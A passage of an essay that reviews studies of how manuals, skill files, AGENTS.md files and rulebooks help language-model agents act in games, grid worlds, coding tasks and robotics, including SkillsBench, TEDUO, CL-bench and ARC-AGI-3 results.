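Without the paper, the agent did worse than random play. That result probably exaggerates the value of knowing the rules, because the summary also supplied the list of possible actions. The difference between 8.2 and 12.3 is more informative, and suggests that facts about how actions work provided much of the benefit and that objectives and advice added a good deal more.

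The table supports the second view, at least for the models of 2023. When GPT-4 was given the full summary but asked only for an action, it scored 2.4, about the same as random play. The prompt contained the right text and pretraining had covered the vocabulary, but GPT-4 needed the nine questions to apply the text consistently from one step to the next.

### Teaching a language model how a grid world works

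Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*, found a similar gap with short instructions. They tested Llama 3 in BabyAI, a grid world with commands such as "go to the red ball" or "put the green box next to the blue key". The model with 8 billion parameters carried out 17% of the commands, and the one with 70 billion carried out 14%. With example solutions and step-by-step reasoning, the larger model reached only 21%. The models often walked into walls or tried to open doors before going to them.

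Their remedy, TEDUO, teaches the model the environment's dynamics from recordings. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action and the next state, without any reward or any indication of what the player was trying to do. The recordings can come from poor players. The method also needs a list of goals in words, and has three steps:

1. A language model judges which recorded states satisfy which goals. Small networks learn to reproduce these judgements, which makes it cheap to label the whole collection. The language model also simplifies the states, for example by treating irrelevant objects as walls.
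2. For each goal, a standard algorithm called Q-learning works out the best actions from the labelled recordings.
3. The researchers train Llama 3 to produce these action sequences when it gets the goal and the starting state.

The second step repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

to each recorded step, where r is 1 if the next state s′ satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The maximum selects the best known continuation from s′, even if it comes from a different recording. If one player wandered up to a door and another wandered from the door to the ball, the algorithm can join the two halves into one good route. Imitating the recordings directly would also copy the wandering.

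The researchers used 800,000 recorded steps and 500 training goals. For comparison, they trained a smaller network with FiLM layers to imitate the policies from step 2. These are the success rates:

| Agent | Familiar grids and goals | New grids | New goals | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 69% | 45% | 15% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B with TEDUO | 65% | 53% | 55% | 45% |

The smaller network did slightly better than TEDUO on what it was trained on, but it nearly always failed on new goals. TEDUO's success rate fell by only 10 percentage points on new goals, so Llama's knowledge of language evidently helped once the model had learned how the grid worked.

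Pouplin and colleagues tested Llama before and after the training to see whether a simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity that the agent was facing an obstacle. Before training, the classifier scored about 80%, where chance is 50%, yet the model mostly chose to move forward whether or not something was in the way. After training, the classifier scored nearly 100%, and the model usually turned. The untrained model therefore had much of the relevant information but didn't use it to choose an action.

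A model trained with TEDUO could also combine the skills it learned. An agent trained only to pick up boxes, or only to open doors, never managed to fetch a box from behind a closed door. An agent trained on both tasks separately succeeded 60% of the time.

These results don't show that a manual would have failed, because no version of the model got a written description of the grid's rules instead of training. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Even at the time, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which was the same size but trained to reason at length, reached 32% without any BabyAI training, though its answers were about 100 times longer.

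### Agents with skill files

By 2026, many people were writing manuals for language model agents in the form of *skills*. A skill is a folder containing a text file of guidance for a class of tasks, often with scripts and reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills. A skill works much like a manual with strategy advice, since it applies to any suitable task, and the task itself is given separately as an instruction.

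Li and colleagues collected 87 tasks, such as detecting network intrusions and analysing financial filings, with automatic tests of the results. They ran 18 combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. Each combination attempted each task three times with the relevant skills and three times without them. They didn't allow the skills to contain the solution, and they never specified in the instructions which skill to use.

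Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4 to 26 points. The best combination, which used GPT-5.5, went from 51.5% to 67.3%. The gains were largest in natural science (29 points) and smallest in software engineering (12) and mathematics (10), where the skills contained less that was new to the models.

The average gain probably overstates how much a typical skill helps, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. They also had no control like the scrambled *Civilization II* manual, so some of the gain could come from having more text of any kind, as they acknowledge. Some of the most helpful skills included details that the tests checked, such as the required file format. Those details define success, so these skills served partly as more complete instructions.

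The agents usually opened the right skill, so finding the file was rarely the problem. The amount of text in it seems to have mattered more:

| Length of the skill | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 points |
| Standard | 21.5 points |
| Detailed | 14.5 points |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 points |

This looks like the old filtering problem, but the comparison is between different tasks, and advice may have been less useful in the tasks with the longest skills.

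Skills lowered the success rate on 13 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 of 54 attempts, which could easily be chance. But the records of these attempts show a plausible cause. Some skills prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task needed, and the agent followed it instead of the simpler approach it would otherwise have taken.

When three of the combinations had to write their own skills before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent didn't find the skills it had written, and sometimes it had confidently written things that were wrong. Good advice from people therefore added something the models did not already have.

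### Descriptions that the agent can check for itself

Programmers also write files, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to inform agents about a single software project. These files often combine both kinds of text: instructions, such as which tool to use for running tests, and descriptions, such as how the project's folders are organised.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Files written by language models lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks and by 0.5 points on 300 tasks from more popular projects. These drops could also be chance, but the model-written files reliably raised the cost by 20% to 23%.

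The agents followed the instructions in the files. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The descriptions were much less useful. The agents generally took as many steps to reach a relevant file with an overview of the project as without one, and one agent took more, even though an overview should help an agent find the right part of the code sooner.

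The earlier bound on what a manual can add, I(a; Z | o) ≤ H(Z | o), suggests a reason. An agent can list the folders and search the code in a few commands, so the overview's contents soon become part of the observations o, and little uncertainty remains for the text to remove. The most useful skills contained information an agent couldn't find this way.

The tests checked only whether the code worked. A file that specifies a coding style can be useful even if it doesn't raise the success rate, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend using the files for this sort of requirement.

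### Texts that go beyond what the model knows

A model trained on most of the internet may succeed without using the manual, much as a robot can often do the right thing without its instruction. To test whether the model uses the manual, researchers need rules that it couldn't have learned before or that contradict what it has learned.

For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 texts of this kind, with 1,899 tasks. Some texts are entirely invented, such as the laws of a fictional country or the syntax of a new programming language. In others, the experts altered real material, such as a scientific definition or a technical document. The rest cover specialised or very recent subjects. Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

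Given the texts, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These rates are low partly because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a list, which has 16.6 requirements on average. If the requirements were independent and equally hard, a model could meet about 92% of them and still solve only 25% of the tasks, since 0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25.

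In one task, the model is given the documentation for a drone system, and a user who wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material asks it to skip the safety checks with a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out the drone's number, its destination and the documented call for requesting airspace. Spotting that a function is missing from a document takes one lookup, while writing the whole plan requires combining several passages with the details of the request.

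For every model, more than half of the failures involved ignoring something in the text, and at least 60% involved misapplying it (a single answer can do both). The better models ignored the text less often but misapplied it about as often as the others. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for helping models with these tasks brought only limited gains over putting the full text in the prompt. These models therefore had trouble both choosing the right passage and applying it.

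The altered texts come closest to directly testing whether models follow a text that contradicts what they already know, but the main results don't list them separately. A clearer test would give the same model two versions of a rulebook, one with a familiar rule reversed, and count how often the model's behaviour changed.

SPRING includes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers deleted the rule that making a wooden pickaxe requires a crafting table nearby, on which 11 later achievements depend. Minecraft has the same requirement, so GPT-4 had probably seen it before, but it still followed the incomplete text and tried to make the pickaxe without a table. It worked out what was missing after several failures, and the lost time reduced the reward by about a quarter.

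### Turning the rulebook into a program

A language model can also translate the rules into code, which a planning algorithm then uses to choose moves. Dainese and colleagues tried this on a simplified Read to Fight Monsters. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended it to ten two-player games, four of which they invented so that no model could have seen them.

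Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a written description of the rules and five recordings of games played with random moves. It writes Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the reward, what each player can see and when the game ends. As in the earlier work, the model corrects its program until the program predicts every recorded move or the budget runs out. The planner then simulates 1,000 continuations before each move. In games with hidden cards, Gemini also writes a function that guesses a hidden history consistent with what the player has seen.

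The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, choosing its moves directly from the same rules and recordings. The planner with the translated rules did at least as well in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, it beat Gemini every time and played about as well as a planner with the real game code.

Both players used the same model and text, so the comparison separates understanding the rules from acting on them. Gemini interpreted the rules of most of these games well enough to write a nearly perfect program, but it couldn't use them to choose equally good moves. This is good evidence for the second view, at least for a model from 2025.

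The program also separates the kinds of text again. A description of dynamics becomes part of the function that predicts the next state, while a statement of the aim becomes part of the reward function. Strategy advice belongs in neither, but it would fit in the functions that Lehrach and colleagues also asked Gemini to write for estimating how good a position is. They could test the rules against recordings, but they had no correct values to compare these estimates with, so they had to choose among several versions by having them play a tournament. The estimates clearly helped in a bargaining game but made no difference in most of the other games.

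The exceptions show the method's limits. Gin rummy has a complicated scoring procedure, and after 500 attempts the program predicted only 75% to 79% of the test moves correctly (the paper's text and table give different figures). The program still beat Gemini, largely because Gemini often failed to produce a legal move in time.

### A rule missing from the rulebook

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, used models from the GPT-5.4 family to examine what happens when the rulebook is incomplete. The researcher first confirmed that translating the rules helps. In Connect Four, the planner with the translated rules beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1.

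The main test used a board game with an extra rule that decides some games by counting the remaining pieces. The rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program that lacks the rule can get a perfect score on a test of random games and be right about more than 98% of the positions the planner considers. A planner using such a program still won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a planner with the correct rules, because the program's few mistakes were about who had won.

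For a rule like this, the expected harm is

danger = C × (1 − r)^N

where C is the loss in win rate if the rule is missing, r is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of random games in the test. The second factor is the probability that none of the N games reveals the mistake. With r = 0.025, five random games would miss it 88% of the time, and a hundred games 8% of the time. With C = 0.091, the danger is 0.080 for five games and 0.007 for a hundred.

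This formula assumes that the model corrects its program once the test reveals a mistake. But when the prompt left out the rule, neither the larger nor the smaller model inferred it from examples, even examples chosen to show it. Both did encode the rules they had in writing. Aguilar Martín concludes that completing the description is more effective than adding examples.

A sentence in a manual can therefore help a model more than many recordings, even if the model knows a lot about games. But this finding concerns a model that writes a program from recordings. The SPRING agent discovered its missing rule by trying things and seeing them fail, which recordings don't allow.

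### Robots with appliance manuals

With a program or a text summary of the screen, the language model doesn't have to connect words to the things they refer to. A robot in a kitchen has to do this and also press the appliance's buttons. Tests of robots that read appliance manuals have so far left out parts of this task.

*RealAppliance* (2025) points out gaps in two of these systems. ApBot, the system from *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals*, was evaluated with a simulated appliance that reported its exact state after every action, whereas a real microwave gives the robot only a display to look at. ManualPlan, which Long and colleagues built for their CheckManual benchmark, used artificial manuals whose text and pictures differ considerably from real ones. In their trial with a real robot arm, they also stored the correct movement for each step, because errors would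 otherwise have accumulated over a long task.

*RealAppliance* introduces a benchmark with real manuals and simulated appliances that respond visibly to the robot. It gives separate scores for understanding the manual, finding the parts it mentions, planning the actions, and correcting the plan after seeing the result. A language model mostly helps with understanding the manual and planning. Finding the right knob is the grounding problem that the robot policies discussed earlier often failed to solve, even with a one-sentence instruction.

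### Games without any text

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests the opposite situation, using interactive games without instructions or a manual, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The 30-point difference shows that the surrounding software still matters a great deal, as it did for SPRING in 2023. But the model can evidently work out unfamiliar rules without reading about them.

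This lowers the value of some manuals. When an agent can experiment safely, a manual only saves it time, and saves less as the agent gets better at experimenting. Language models' earlier difficulty with acting also looks less permanent. Llama 3 walked into walls in a grid world even though it had the goal in writing, but GPT-6.2 Astra can finish games whose goal it has to work out itself.

Manuals remain useful where experiments are risky, slow or impossible. In MESSENGER, touching the wrong entity ends the game, so even an agent that is good at experimenting needs the sentence that identifies the enemy. A robot that tries every setting on an oven may ruin the food or damage the oven. The rule about counting pieces is a milder case, because it applies so rarely that an agent might play many games before noticing it.

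Better exploration can replace part of what a manual provides about T, but information about R that depends on a person's wishes still has to come from that person. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the goal is built in, and the agent can tell from the game's response when it has reached it. An agent that explored the kitchen thoroughly could learn how the oven works, which bin is green and where the watering can is, but it would still have to be told where the user wants the watering can. Exploration also can't replace the parts of a manual that set requirements, such as a company's rule about who may approve a dismissal.
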